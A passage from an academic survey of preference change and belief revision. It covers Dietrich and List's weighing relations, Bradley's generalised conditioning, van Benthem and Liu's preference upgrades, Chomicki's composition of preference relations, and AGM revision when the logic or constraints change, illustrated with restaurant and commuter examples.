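If Ines cares only about professors one year and only about mathematics the next, her preference between medicine and physics reverses while her weighing relation stays the same. Dietrich and List show that two axioms guarantee a single weighing relation, provided that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing just the properties they share. One axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between alternatives with the same motivating properties. The other requires her preference between two alternatives to stay the same when a property that neither has starts to motivate her. So when Ines starts caring about mathematics as well as professors, she must still prefer medicine to biology.

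Now suppose Ines has a strong aversion to mathematics, with the weighing relation {G} > { } > {G, L} > {L}. If both properties motivate her, medicine comes first and physics last. If only G does, medicine beats physics, which ties with biology. If only L does, medicine ties with biology, and physics is again last. If neither does, all three tie. She does not prefer physics to medicine in any of these motivational states. Yet people who hated mathematics sometimes come to love it, and Ines could do so only if her weighing relation changed. Dietrich and List do not explain how such a change happens. It is hard to think of a principle of rationality that would require her to weigh the same properties in the same way all her life, and it would be bold to conjecture a psychological law that people do.

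A defender could instead add a property. Dietrich and List distinguish properties by how they are described, so two properties can belong to exactly the same alternatives. Suppose physics also has the property of containing elegant proofs, and the weighing relation ranks that property above { }. When only that property motivates Ines, she prefers physics to medicine, and her weighing relation has not changed. But without limits on the list of properties, a theorist can do this for any history of preferences. The theorist can give each course its own property for each year of Ines's life, such as "being physics, as Ines sees it at twenty", let only that year's properties motivate her, and have the weighing relation rank them in the order Ines ranks the courses that year. The weighing relation then never changes, but only because it already contains her ranking for every year.

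The model may also just relocate fundamental change rather than remove it. A weighing relation looks a lot like a preference over sets of properties instead of courses. If it is one, then Ines's preferences over courses are derived from it, much as the preference for the winning ticket was derived, except that salience plays the role information played there. A change in the weighing relation would then be the fundamental change, and the model has no input for that.

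### Updating probabilities and desirabilities together

Bradley's paper on Stigler and Becker compares three Bayesian models, each holding less fixed than the one before. Classical conditioning explains preference changes by new information alone. Jeffrey conditioning also lets the agent's prior beliefs change, and generalised conditioning lets fundamental desires change too.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, works within Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent has a probability p(X) and a desirability v(X) for every proposition X. The desirability of X measures how welcome the news that X is true would be. It is an average over the different ways in which X could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is given X. An input to generalised conditioning consists of new probabilities and desirabilities for the cells of a partition, which is a list of propositions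 E₁, E₂, ... of which exactly one is true. If q and w are the new probability and desirability functions, then for every X:

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Eᵢ) · q(Eᵢ)

w(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Eᵢ) + w(Eᵢ) − v(Eᵢ)] · q(Eᵢ | X)

The probability equation is Jeffrey's own rule. It keeps the old probability of X given each cell and reweights the cells by their new probabilities. The desirability equation takes the old desirability of X together with each cell, adds the change in that cell's desirability, and averages the results.

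One of Bradley's examples is a person who decides to get fit and changes her attitude to a long walk to work. Suppose that she walks on half of all days and sets off early on half of all days, and that she walks on 90% of the early days and 10% of the late ones. She dislikes walking, so "I walk today" has a desirability of −2 and "I don't walk today" has 2, whatever time she sets off. The desirability of setting off early is then 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6, and that of setting off late is 1.6. When she decides to get fit, the values for walking and not walking swap, and her beliefs stay as they were. For setting off early, the desirability equation gives

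(−2 + 2 + 2) × 0.9 + (2 − 2 − 2) × 0.1 = 1.6

and for setting off late it gives −1.6. She now prefers early starts, although the input concerned only walking.

Bradley proves that this is the right way to update when the agent's conditional preferences are rigid, meaning that for each cell, her preferences on the supposition that the cell is true are the same before and after. If the commuter would rather phone her mother than listen to the radio on the walk, getting keener on walking shouldn't change that. The theorem also requires the agent's preferences to satisfy the axioms of Jeffrey's theory at both times.

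Bradley defines the desirability of X given E as v(X and E) − v(E) + v(T), where T is a tautology. Jeffrey and others, including James Joyce, equate it with v(X and E). But when the commuter becomes keener on walking, the desirability of "I walk and phone my mother" rises, so on their definition her attitude to phoning given that she walks must also change. Bradley concludes that their definition is wrong. Both definitions rank propositions in the same order on a given supposition, so they differ in the degrees of conditional desire they assign, not in conditional preferences.

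Rigidity can fail because the way a person learns a proposition may disturb attitudes that the proposition has no bearing on. Bradley mentions a person who learns about the effects of heavy drinking by doing the drinking, and another who learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it. Rigidity can also fail for good reasons. If I learn that someone is going to take the bus, I may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so lower my probability that he will be late given that he takes it. Because of apparent counterexamples like this, Bradley suggests that the theorem may describe where generalised conditioning applies rather than justify using it everywhere.

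According to Grüne-Yanoff, a later paper by Bradley shows that for any two pairs of probability and desirability functions, there is some partition on which generalised conditioning leads from one pair to the other. The rule has a restricted domain, but it can reach every state because the partition is not fixed in advance. Suppose that getting fit does affect what the commuter wants to do on the walk, and she now prefers the radio to phoning her mother. Her preferences given that she walks are no longer rigid, so the rule cannot be applied to the partition into walking and not walking. But the theorist can split the walking cell into "walks and phones" and "walks and listens to the radio". The change inside the old cell then becomes a change between two new ones, which is part of the input.

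If there are finitely many possibilities, the theorist can keep splitting until every cell is a single possibility that admits no further division. Take this finest partition, and assume that the agent previously gave each possibility some probability. For any proposition X, each cell either implies X or excludes it, which simplifies both equations:

- p(X | Eᵢ) is 1 if Eᵢ implies X and 0 if it excludes X. So q(X) is the sum of the new probabilities of the possibilities in which X is true.
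- If Eᵢ implies X, then "X and Eᵢ" is just Eᵢ, so v(X and Eᵢ) and v(Eᵢ) cancel and leave w(Eᵢ). If Eᵢ excludes X, its weight is 0. So w(X) is the average of the new desirabilities of the possibilities in which X is true, weighted by their new probabilities.

Both p and v have disappeared. The agent would end up in the same state wherever she started, because the input already contains her entire new state and the equations only add it up. In the commuter's case, by contrast, an input about walking produced an attitude to early starts that was not in the input.

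The finite case is only an illustration, because Ethan Bolker's standard representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory assumes that every possibility can be divided further. There is then no finest partition, so the universal result seems to need a qualification. Suppose someone thinks a train is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next hour, and then comes to think it will probably be late, with the likelihood rising smoothly through the hour. Generalised conditioning multiplies all the probabilities within a cell by the same factor, but this change needs a different factor for every moment. No finite or countable partition reproduces it exactly, although increasingly fine partitions come arbitrarily close.

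In the restaurant case, the rule doesn't help even with a partition of three cells: eating Afghan, Bangladeshi and Chinese food. Grüne-Yanoff points out that when the diner asks how desirable Bangladeshi food should now be, the desirability equation reduces to w(B) = w(B). The diner has to supply that number herself, so all three rankings that put Chinese above Afghan remain possible.

The universal result covers a change between any two pairs of probability and desirability functions, but only agents who satisfy certain axioms have such a pair. It therefore doesn't cover a change in criteria that leaves an agent violating those axioms. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms include completeness, transitivity, a continuity condition, averaging and impartiality. Averaging places "X or Y" between X and Y in the ranking if X and Y exclude each other and one is better. Impartiality makes it possible to derive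 probabilities from preferences. If Tomas's preferences have become cyclic, no desirability function represents them, so generalised conditioning can't produce them on any partition.

While Tomas still has his original ranking, the problem is instead that the model doesn't represent his change of mind. We can suppose that rejecting transitivity left his probabilities and desirabilities as they were. The same pair of functions then represents him before and after, and generalised conditioning links the two states by an input that changes nothing. Bradley's extension to agents without settled opinions, which represents them by sets of such pairs, would also treat him as unchanged.

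### Putting the criteria into the state

The theorist can record Tomas's change by enlarging what counts as a state. Let a state be a pair ⟨R, T⟩, where R is the agent's preference relation and T is the set of criteria that she accepts. Earlier, T was part of the model. Now it is part of the agent. The theorist can then proceed in three steps:

1. List the states that the agent passes through.
2. Give every transition from one state to another its own label, and call the labels inputs.
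3. Define an update function that takes a state and a label and returns the state to which that transition leads.

Tomas starts with his ranking and with transitivity among his criteria. The input "coffee cups" moves him to a state with the same ranking but without transitivity. The update function does not change. In this sense his criteria change is an input to a fixed model.

This construction always yields a function. Different transitions get different labels, so the same state and input never have two results. If two diners with the same preferences and criteria eat the same dinner and only one changes her mind, the theorist gives the two dinners different labels.

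For a fixed, finite set of alternatives, a theorist can build the model without first knowing the agent's history. Three restaurants yield nine ordered pairs, counting the pairs that compare a restaurant with itself, and therefore 2⁹ = 512 possible preference relations. Each criterion permits some of these relations and excludes the others, so the criteria an agent accepts together determine a set of permitted relations. There are 2⁵¹² such sets. Combining each relation with each set gives 2⁵²¹ states, a finite number with 157 digits, so the theorist can specify all the states and transitions in advance. This count treats two criteria as the same if they permit the same relations among the three restaurants, and it leaves out criteria about gambles. If a fourth restaurant opens, she needs a larger model, and new possibilities also raise further problems.

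Every preference change can be described as an input to a fixed model, but this tells us little, because in the enlarged model a single input can lead from any of the 2⁵²¹ states to any other. The model would fit Mira no worse if she reversed her whole ranking after tasting one dumpling, or if she accepted transitivity on weekdays and rejected it at weekends. Hansson's model, by contrast, excludes C ≻ B ≻ A for the diner who comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan food, so someone who ended up with that ranking would be a counterexample to it, at least as a description of how people revise their preferences.

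The labelled model represents a change by linking a state before it to a state after it. To explain the change, a model must also rule out some alternatives, which requires a restriction on the update rule and a way to identify the input without looking at the result. If we can only find out a dinner's label by seeing what Mira prefers afterwards, the label can't explain her preference.

Dietrich and List ask whether their account is compatible with every possible behaviour, and answer that it needs additional hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable situations produce them, and how the agent weighs properties. Even one such hypothesis can make the account testable. If at most three properties can motivate an agent at once, each alternative has one of at most 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so she can't rank nine cakes without ties. If she does, either the hypothesis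 or the account is wrong. The diary version of Ines's weighing relation is compatible with any evidence only because it places no limit on the properties.

Lang and van der Torre's model limits which preference changes can be attributed to learning. Suppose the sushi eater learns something that was already true in all the states she found most plausible, and her plausibility ranking doesn't change. They prove that her preferences then stay the same, whichever of several ways she uses to compare sets of states. If she had assumed the fish was fresh, learned that it was, and no longer wanted to eat it, their model couldn't attribute the change to what she had learned.

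Generalised conditioning also has content when the theorist chooses the partition beforehand. With the cells "walks" and "doesn't walk", it implies that the commuter will come to prefer early starts. If she doesn't, her preferences given that she walks, or given that she doesn't, must have changed too. Bradley notes that people often don't realise everything they have learned from an experience, and that they can discover this when rigidity fails. Rigidity can't fail on the finest partition, so they can't discover it that way there.

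A theory of criteria change would therefore need a rule that excludes some changes in the pair ⟨R, T⟩. A simple candidate is that people who give up a criterion keep all their current comparisons. Tomas fits this rule. The rule would be false if a reader stopped accepting transitivity on reading about the coffee cups and at the same moment stopped preferring Afghan food to Chinese.

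## Can an ordinary input change which criteria preferences satisfy?

Tomas stopped accepting transitivity because he thought about transitivity. Preferences can also start or stop satisfying a criterion without anyone thinking about it, as a side effect of an input about holidays or restaurants. Such an input changes only which criteria the preferences satisfy, and the agent may still accept the old ones. Hansson's operations return only states that obey T, so they rule out side effects that violate it. Other update rules specify how to edit a preference relation without specifying which criteria the result will satisfy.

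### Taking a suggestion

A friend says "Let's take a trip!" to someone who is indifferent between travelling and staying at home. In *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, van Benthem and Liu (2007) model what happens if the listener accepts the suggestion. Dynamic logics treat an event, such as a suggestion, as an operation that turns one model into another. Each model contains possible worlds and a relation ≽ ("at least as good as") between them. The relation must be transitive, and every world must be at least as good as itself, but completeness is optional.

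When the agent accepts the suggestion that φ, she deletes every comparison A ≽ B in which φ is false at A and true at B. She keeps all her other comparisons and adds none. The indifferent traveller starts with "trip ≽ home" and "home ≽ trip". She deletes the second, so she now prefers the trip.

A suggestion always preserves transitivity. Suppose instead that after a suggestion A ≽ B and B ≽ C hold but A ≽ C does not. A suggestion adds no preferences, so A ≽ B and B ≽ C also held before. The old relation was transitive, so A ≽ C held too, and the agent must have deleted it. That means φ is false at A and true at C. But if φ is true at B, she must have deleted A ≽ B as well, and if φ is false at B, she must have deleted B ≽ C. Either case contradicts the assumption that A ≽ B and B ≽ C both hold afterwards.

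Completeness can fail with only two worlds. If the traveller strictly prefers to stay at home, her only comparison is "home ≽ trip". Accepting the suggestion deletes that comparison and leaves her with no view. Van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, illustrates the operator with a person who accepts advice to drink beer rather than wine and so comes to prefer beer. This holds if the person was indifferent before, but someone who strictly preferred wine ends up with no view about the two.

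More generally, after a suggestion that φ, the agent can compare a φ world with a not-φ world only if the φ world was already at least as good. Complete preferences therefore stay complete if the suggestion only breaks ties, but become incomplete if it goes against even one strict preference. Opposite suggestions can also make preferences incomplete. "Let's take a trip" followed by "Let's stay at home" leaves an indifferent traveller unable to compare the two options, because the traveller deletes one comparison each time. Further suggestions can't restore completeness, since they never add comparisons. Van Benthem and Liu call a sequence of suggestions coherent if it keeps complete preferences complete, but they leave open which sequences are coherent.

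A suggestion can also make preferences violate a self-knowledge criterion, which requires that an agent who prefers something knows that she does. Van Benthem and Liu imagine someone who can't tell whether she is asleep or awake, prefers being asleep, and knows it. Then she accepts a suggestion that waking life isn't so bad. In the new model, she still prefers being asleep if she is asleep, but prefers being awake if she is awake. Since she can't tell which she is, she no longer knows what she prefers.

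### Adding comparisons instead

Van Benthem and Liu also consider stronger upgrades. One rule only adds comparisons, making every φ world at least as good as every not-φ world. Another, known as radical upgrade, puts every φ world strictly above every not-φ world and keeps the old order within each group.

Suppose the traveller likes staying at home best, then a sunny trip, then a rainy one. The three rules for accepting "take a trip" give three different results:

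| Rule | Her comparisons afterwards | Transitive | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Sunny ≻ rainy, and no view about home | Yes | No |
| Adding only | Home ~ sunny, home ~ rainy, sunny ≻ rainy | No | Yes |
| Radical upgrade | Sunny ≻ rainy ≻ home | Yes | Yes |

The middle row fails transitivity in the same way as the thousand cups of coffee. A rainy trip is as good as home and home is as good as a sunny trip, but a rainy trip isn't as good as a sunny one.

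Radical upgrade ranks every φ world above every not-φ world and keeps the old order within each group, so a complete order stays complete. It also preserves transitivity, because a chain of comparisons can pass from the φ worlds to the not-φ worlds but never back. But the traveller must now prefer even a rainy trip to staying at home, which her friend may not have meant. Van Benthem and Liu say that the rule gives the latest suggestion the force of a command, and that this is often too strong.

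The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a correspondence that helps explain the difference. Suppose an agent ranks worlds by a list of considerations in order of importance. Adding a new consideration at the top of the list has the same effect as a radical upgrade. Adding it without deciding how it weighs against the others has the same effect as a suggestion. The traveller loses her view about home because home does better on her old considerations and worse on the new one, and she hasn't decided which matters more.

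### Combining two relations

An input can also be a whole preference relation. In *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, Chomicki considers a shopper who searches a car database and revises her preferences when she sees the results. At first, her only preference is for newer cars over older ones of the same make, so the search returns a 2002 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. She then adds that she prefers a Volkswagen to any other car of the same year, and the Kia disappears from the results.

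Chomicki works with strict preferences only, so a tie and a missing view look the same. A strict partial order is a transitive relation in which nothing is better than itself. A weak order is a strict partial order that sorts the alternatives into layers, with everything in a higher layer better than everything in a lower one. The strict preferences of anyone whose ≽ is complete and transitive form a weak order. There are three ways to combine an old relation with a new one:

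- **Union** keeps every comparison from both.
- **Prioritised composition** follows the new relation on every pair that it ranks, and the old one on the rest.
- **Pareto composition** puts A above B if one relation does so and the other doesn't put B above A.

Two relations conflict directly if they rank some pair in opposite ways. If they don't, all three methods give the same result. Chomicki proves the following:

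| Relations combined | Method | Direct conflicts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak orders | Prioritised | Yes | Weak order |
| Two weak orders | Pareto | Yes | Strict partial order |
| Two weak orders | Any | No | Weak order |
| Old strict partial order, new weak order | Prioritised | Yes | Strict partial order |
| An interval order and a strict partial order | Any, adding what transitivity requires | No | Strict partial order |

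In the second row, completeness can fail. Suppose a diner prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and gives equal authority to a guidebook that ranks Chinese first, Afghan second and Bangladeshi third. Pareto composition keeps only the preferences the two rankings share, so she still prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi but no longer ranks Chinese against either, even though both original rankings were complete.

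An interval order, in the last row, is a strict partial order in which A ≻ B and C ≻ D always bring with them A ≻ D or C ≻ B. An example from Chomicki and Song, in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, shows what can happen without this condition. Suppose a buyer is looking at a newer and an older Volkswagen and a newer and an older Kia. She starts with two preferences:

- newer Volkswagen ≻ older Volkswagen
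- newer Kia ≻ older Kia

After seeing photographs, she adds two more:

- older Volkswagen ≻ newer Kia
- older Kia ≻ newer Volkswagen

Each list is a strict partial order, and no pair of cars appears in both, so she has not contradicted any earlier preference. But the four preferences together form a cycle. Every car is worse than some other car, so a search for the best ones returns nothing.

If her original preferences had formed an interval order, she would also have preferred the newer Volkswagen to the older Kia, or the newer Kia to the older Volkswagen. One of her new preferences would then have conflicted directly with an old one, and she could have noticed this by checking pairs. Adding the new preferences one at a time also produces a direct conflict. Once she adds the first, transitivity implies that she prefers the newer Volkswagen to the older Kia, which the second contradicts.

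Giving priority to the new relation doesn't always prevent cycles either. The diner who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and comes to prefer C to A can replace A ≻ C with C ≻ A, but she still has A ≻ B and B ≻ C, which complete a cycle. The fourth row of the table doesn't help her, because C ≻ A alone is not a weak order over three restaurants. It becomes one if she also places B. If she puts B level with A, prioritised composition gives C ≻ A ≻ B, and if she puts B level with C, it gives B ≻ C ≻ A. These are the two rankings that tied in Hansson's model, so the information she needs to avoid the cycle would also have broken the tie.

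### Two agents and one missing comparison

The criteria a modeller imposes can determine what advice an agent gets. Take Grüne-Yanoff's two agents again, and call the one who prefers A to C Vera and the one with no view about that pair Jon. Both start with A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and come to prefer C to B and, later, B to A. If the model requires only acyclicity, Jon can replace one comparison each time:

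| | Jon's preferences | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| At first | A ≻ B, B ≻ C | No |
| After C ≻ B | A ≻ B, C ≻ B | Yes |
| After B ≻ A | B ≻ A, C ≻ B | No |

Jon's preferences start satisfying transitivity after the first input and stop after the second. They are acyclic throughout, and neither input has anything to do with transitivity.

Vera also holds A ≻ C, so the second input would give her a cycle unless she changes something else too.

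Models that require transitivity, Bradley's among them, cannot represent Jon's missing comparison and so treat him as they treat Vera. The final advice therefore depends on the model:

| Model | Advice to Jon | Advice to Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity only | Keep C ≻ B | Drop C ≻ B or A ≻ C, or weaken one to a tie |
| Transitivity and completeness | Same as Vera | B ≻ A ≻ C or C ≻ B ≻ A |
| Bradley's | Same as Vera | Any ranking with B above A |

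Grüne-Yanoff gives Vera the two rankings in the middle row even when discussing the model that relaxes transitivity. But if acyclicity is the only criterion for her too, reversing a second preference changes more than necessary. She can drop one instead, and if she drops A ≻ C, she has exactly Jon's preferences. Relaxing the criterion thus changes the advice to both agents, including the one whose preferences were transitive all along.

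### Repairing the result or weakening the criterion

When an update produces preferences that violate a criterion, a modeller can repair the preferences or accept a weaker criterion. Chomicki favours preserving the properties of the original relation, partly because the result of one revision may itself be revised. There are also computational reasons, such as a particularly fast search algorithm that works for weak orders. These reasons matter to someone designing a database, but they don't show that a shopper ought to have a complete ranking.

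Repair assumes that the agent is committed to the criterion and would want to comply with it if she noticed the violation. This is plausible for the car buyer, whose cycle leaves her with no best car and at the mercy of a dealer who charges for swaps. It is less plausible for the diner who gave equal authority to her guidebook and was left with A ≻ B and no view about C. Chomicki describes two ways to extend such preferences to a weak order:

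- Put the alternatives that nothing beats in the top layer, those that only the top layer beats in the next, and so on. A and C share the top layer and B comes below them.
- Treat a missing comparison as a tie and add the strict preferences that would follow, except where they contradict each other. A ≻ B and a tie between B and C give A ≻ C, while A ≻ B and a tie between A and C give C ≻ B. The result is A ≻ C ≻ B.

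Afghan food ranks above Chinese under only one of the two repairs. Both repairs put Chinese above Bangladeshi, although the diner's old ranking and the guidebook differed on that comparison. A modeller who uses either repair attributes opinions to the diner that neither source settled.

Van Benthem disagrees with those who regard the loss of order properties as a basic drawback of models like the one for suggestions. He thinks it shows how "fragile" the properties are, and that such updates are a natural source of counterexamples to them. However, such a counterexample is only as good as the update rule behind it, and van Benthem himself calls "suggestion" an informal reading of the operator rather than a full analysis. A defender of completeness could reply that the wine lover should either reject the advice or come to prefer beer. Still, someone who likes wine better and has just been given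 a good reason to drink beer may well not know which to prefer, and it is hard to see why she must decide before she orders a drink.

A modeller who accepts the weaker criterion assumes that the agent could notice the violation and reasonably leave it alone. The violation alone doesn't show this, because the car buyer, like the shopper with the Christmas ornaments, may not have noticed that her preferences form a cycle. If the modeller drops acyclicity to accommodate her, the model no longer includes the reason she would have to change her mind if she noticed.

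A modeller can also repair cycles but leave gaps alone. The car buyer then has to give up one of her four preferences, while the diner can leave Chinese food unranked until she has a reason to rank it.

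## What does belief revision do when its logic or constraints change?

Theorists of belief revision face the same choice between repairing a result and weakening a criterion, because a model's logic can fit a believer poorly, just as transitivity can fit a diner's preferences poorly. They have usually built a separate model for each logic. A few have let the constraints, the rules or the logic change from one state to the next.

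### Where the logic enters

*On AGM for Non-Classical Logics* (Wassermann, 2010) lists six assumptions that AGM makes about its fixed consequence operator, Cn. Three of them define a Tarskian logic, in which premises are among their own consequences, drawing consequences a second time adds nothing, and extra premises never remove a consequence. The other three require that Cn include all classical consequences, that every consequence follow from finitely many premises, and that whatever follows from α and from β separately also follow from "α or β".

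Let K be an agent's beliefs, K − α what remains when she gives up α, and K + α everything that follows from K together with α. The six basic postulates for contraction are:

- Closure: K − α contains everything that follows from it.
- Inclusion: K − α contains nothing that was not in K.
- Vacuity: if α was not in K, nothing changes.
- Success: K − α does not contain α, unless α is a logical truth.
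- Recovery: adding α back to K − α restores all of K.
- Equivalence: giving up logically equivalent sentences has the same result.

Every postulate except inclusion and vacuity depends on the consequence operator Cn, so its meaning can change with Cn even if its wording doesn't. As Wassermann points out, a contraction by α can succeed under a weak logic even if the remaining beliefs still entail α classically.

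If theorists replace classical logic with another logic, recovery is usually the first postulate to fail. Suppose Mira's language contains only strict comparisons between the three restaurants, and her logic consists of transitivity. As before, to give up A ≻ C she must also give up one of her other two preferences, say A ≻ B. If she later takes A ≻ C back, she has A ≻ C and B ≻ C but still no view about A and B. Her language has no "if", so she could not have kept the sentence "if A ≻ C, then A ≻ B", which in a classical language would now restore A ≻ B.

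Flouris proved that a logic has a contraction satisfying all six postulates if and only if the logic is decomposable. In a decomposable logic, for any part of an agent's beliefs that has some content but doesn't entail the rest, there is another set, also weaker than the whole, that combines with it to give back the whole. Mira's logic isn't decomposable, because the only way to get from A ≻ C to all three preferences is to add both A ≻ B and B ≻ C, which together already entail all three. *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief Change Operators* (2026) traces the conflict to combining recovery with success. Without recovery, every Tarskian logic has a contraction that satisfies the other five postulates. Theorists can also replace recovery with relevance, which lets an agent drop a belief only if it could help to imply α. In the logics that AGM was designed for, the postulates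 with relevance are equivalent to those with recovery.

Revision depends on the logic in two further ways. AGM usually defines revising by α as giving up "not α" and then adding α, but some logics can't express "not α". AGM also relies on the classical principle that a contradiction entails everything. One postulate for revision permits only beliefs that follow from the old beliefs together with the new one. In classical logic, this postulate excludes nothing when the new belief contradicts the old ones, because everything follows. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail everything, so the postulate restricts the result even then.

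### Giving up a rule

All of this concerns a theorist who chooses a logic once. Now suppose a believer moves from one logic, Cn₁, to a weaker one, Cn₂, which allows fewer inferences. AGM represents her by a closed set K, one that contains all its own consequences. Since K is closed under the old logic,

Cn₂(K) ⊆ Cn₁(K) = K

and K is closed under the new logic too. Everything she derived by the abandoned rule is still there, and conservatism gives her no reason to remove it.

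The alternative is to represent her by a belief base, which need not be closed. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, describes closed sets as an idealisation and bases as finite sets of the agent's basic, explicit beliefs. Some theorists use a base only as a compact way to write a closed set. Wassermann follows those who take it to contain the beliefs that have independent standing, and on this view how an agent acquired a belief matters.

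It would matter for Tomas. Suppose he has compared Afghan with Bangladeshi food and Bangladeshi with Chinese, and prefers Afghan to Chinese only because he inferred it by transitivity. A friend has the same three preferences but judged each pair directly. Then both of them give up transitivity:

| Representation | While they accept transitivity | After they give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set, either diner | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | All three remain |
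| Tomas's base: A ≻ B, B ≻ C | A ≻ C follows | A ≻ C no longer follows |
| Friend's base: all three | A ≻ C is in the base | All three remain |

Both diners have the same closed set, so it can't justify treating them differently. Using it also means assuming that people who give up a criterion keep all their current comparisons. With bases, that assumption is true of the friend, but it is true of Tomas only if he finds a new reason to prefer Afghan food to Chinese.

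The drawback is that two bases with the same consequences can lead to different results. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (2017) accepts this for logic programs, which are sets of rules that a computer can apply. Some operations on bases also work poorly when repeated. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) notes that a method by the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel sometimes replaces an entire base with one compound sentence, which the next contraction may discard.

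### Repealing a law

AGM grew partly out of the study of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had worked together on changes in legal codes before they began working with Gärdenfors. One problem in this field is derogation, the removal of a norm from a code.

Suppose one town regulation requires restaurants to have a licence, and another requires licensed premises to close by midnight. Together they imply that restaurants must close by midnight. If the council repeals the first, a lawyer would expect the closing time for restaurants to lapse, since nobody enacted it separately. A belief base gives this result because it contains only the enacted regulations, whereas a closed set also contains their consequences and so keeps the closing time when only the first regulation is removed.

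Suppose instead that the council wants to let restaurants stay open later. No regulation directly sets their closing time, so the council has to remove or amend one of the two that imply it. Logic doesn't determine which one, but a ranking of the regulations might. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied codes with such a ranking in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*. If the midnight rule came from parliament and the licensing rule from the council, the licensing rule would rank lower, so the council would change that one.

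Later work by Maranhão (2023) separates changes in validity, meaning which rules belong to a system, from changes in efficacy. Abrogation and explicit or implicit derogation affect validity. *Norm-system revision* argues that several basic concepts in the logic of norms are dynamic, so characterising them requires an account of how a code can change.

The council can delete a regulation, but the regulation also helps determine what else the code requires. Similarly, Tomas can reject transitivity, but he also uses it to extend his preferences. We might therefore treat a change in criteria as the repeal of a rule, although the council can't repeal the logic lawyers use to work out what the remaining regulations imply.

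### Constraints on every result

Other theories protect some sentences from revision altogether. For example, a database may have to respect the rule that nobody has two dates of birth, whatever anyone types into it. Computer scientists call this an integrity constraint. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, discuss constraints on belief merging, which combines information from several equally reliable sources. They give nine conditions for merging under a constraint μ, beginning with these:

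- The result entails μ.
- If μ is consistent, so is the result.
- If the sources are consistent with one another and with μ, the result is simply their conjunction together with μ.

A representation theorem shows that, for any operator satisfying all nine conditions, the sources determine a complete and transitive ranking of possible situations. The result is the set of highest-ranked situations that satisfy the constraint μ. The constraint does not affect the ranking.

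In one of their examples, four owners of flats discuss building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants to build nothing and keep the rent as it is. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent increase. The constraint is that building two or more will raise the rent. One method counts the points on which an outcome departs from each owner's wishes and adds up the four counts. The permissible outcome with the lowest total, 5, is to build all three and raise the rent.

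Suppose the owners find a sponsor, so the constraint no longer holds. If they merge the same four opinions without it, building everything with no rent increase has a total of 3 and is now the best result. But they can work this out only if they still have the original opinions. If they recorded only "build everything and raise the rent", they could not tell whether the rent increase came from the constraint or from someone's wishes. Like Tomas's closed set, the merged result lacks the information they need when a rule no longer applies.

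Since μ is an input to the operator, the theory does restrict what a change in μ can do. Two of the nine conditions imply that when a constraint becomes weaker, either all the old results remain among the best or, as in the owners' case, every new best result violates the old constraint.

A theorist could use transitivity as the constraint. Suppose three friends rank the restaurants A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, and want a joint verdict on each pair. If the verdicts have to be transitive, the three friends' own rankings tie for best, each reversing four of the friends' comparisons. Without the constraint, the best result is the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, which reverses only three. The model works with or without transitivity, but someone outside it has to decide whether transitivity applies.

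Eloranta, Hakli and colleagues (2008), in *Accommodative Belief Revision*, make the protected part belong to the agent. She has beliefs that can change and knowledge that can't. An earlier method revises her beliefs by the input and the constraints together, which breaks down if the two contradict each other. Eloranta and colleagues use two steps instead:

1. Revise the input by the agent's knowledge, to get a modified input that is compatible with it.
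2. Revise the agent's beliefs by the modified input.

For example, someone hears that Jaakko Kuusisto, a winner of the Sibelius violin contest, will give a concert. She knows that Jaakko took part but his brother Pekka won. She assumes the speaker got either the name or the prize wrong, and concludes that one of the brothers will play.

Eloranta and colleagues prove that the agent's beliefs remain consistent, that she accepts any input compatible with her knowledge, and that revision never changes her knowledge. In their computer program, each possible world has a rank that measures how strongly she disbelieves it. When she comes to know a sentence, every world in which it is false gets an infinite rank, and no later step can lower that rank, so she never loses knowledge.

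If she protected transitivity in this way, she would treat the thousand cups of coffee like the concert announcement. She might accept that nobody can taste a single grain of sugar, but she could never accept that preferences may violate transitivity. Giving violations a very high finite rank instead would protect transitivity no better than any other belief, because the program accepts any input whose rank is finite, and a single such input would be enough to overturn it.

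### Changing the logic

Work on AGM for non-classical logics continues, for instance in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026), but most of it varies the logic between models. Da Costa and Bueno's proposal, as described by Wassermann, comes closer to letting an agent change logic. It uses a series of paraconsistent logics, each weaker than the one before. In the first, an agent can believe both α and "not α" without believing everything. If she also believes that α and "not α" are not both true, every sentence follows. She can then either give up some of her beliefs or move to a weaker logic in the series.

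Da Costa and Bueno don't construct an operation for either option. The second option requires a belief base, because a closed set of beliefs would already contain every sentence when she discovers the problem, and moving to a weaker logic would remove none of them. With a base, she can keep her three original beliefs and work out what follows from them in the weaker logic.

Gabbay, Rodrigues and Russo, in *Revision by Translation*, deal with many logics by means of one. Their method has four steps:

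1. Translate the agent's beliefs and the input into classical logic.
2. Write down a classical theory, T, that describes how her own logic works.
3. Revise the translated beliefs by the translated input together with T, using an ordinary AGM operator.
4. Translate back, keeping every sentence of her language whose translation follows from the result.

One example is modal logic, which concerns necessity. "Necessarily β" is true at a world if β is true at every world accessible from it, and classical logic can express this with a relation of accessibility. For the modal logic S4, T contains two sentences: every world is accessible from itself, and accessibility is transitive. Van Benthem and Liu's preference relation has the same two properties, so the method could extend to preferences, with the transitivity of preference as a sentence in T.

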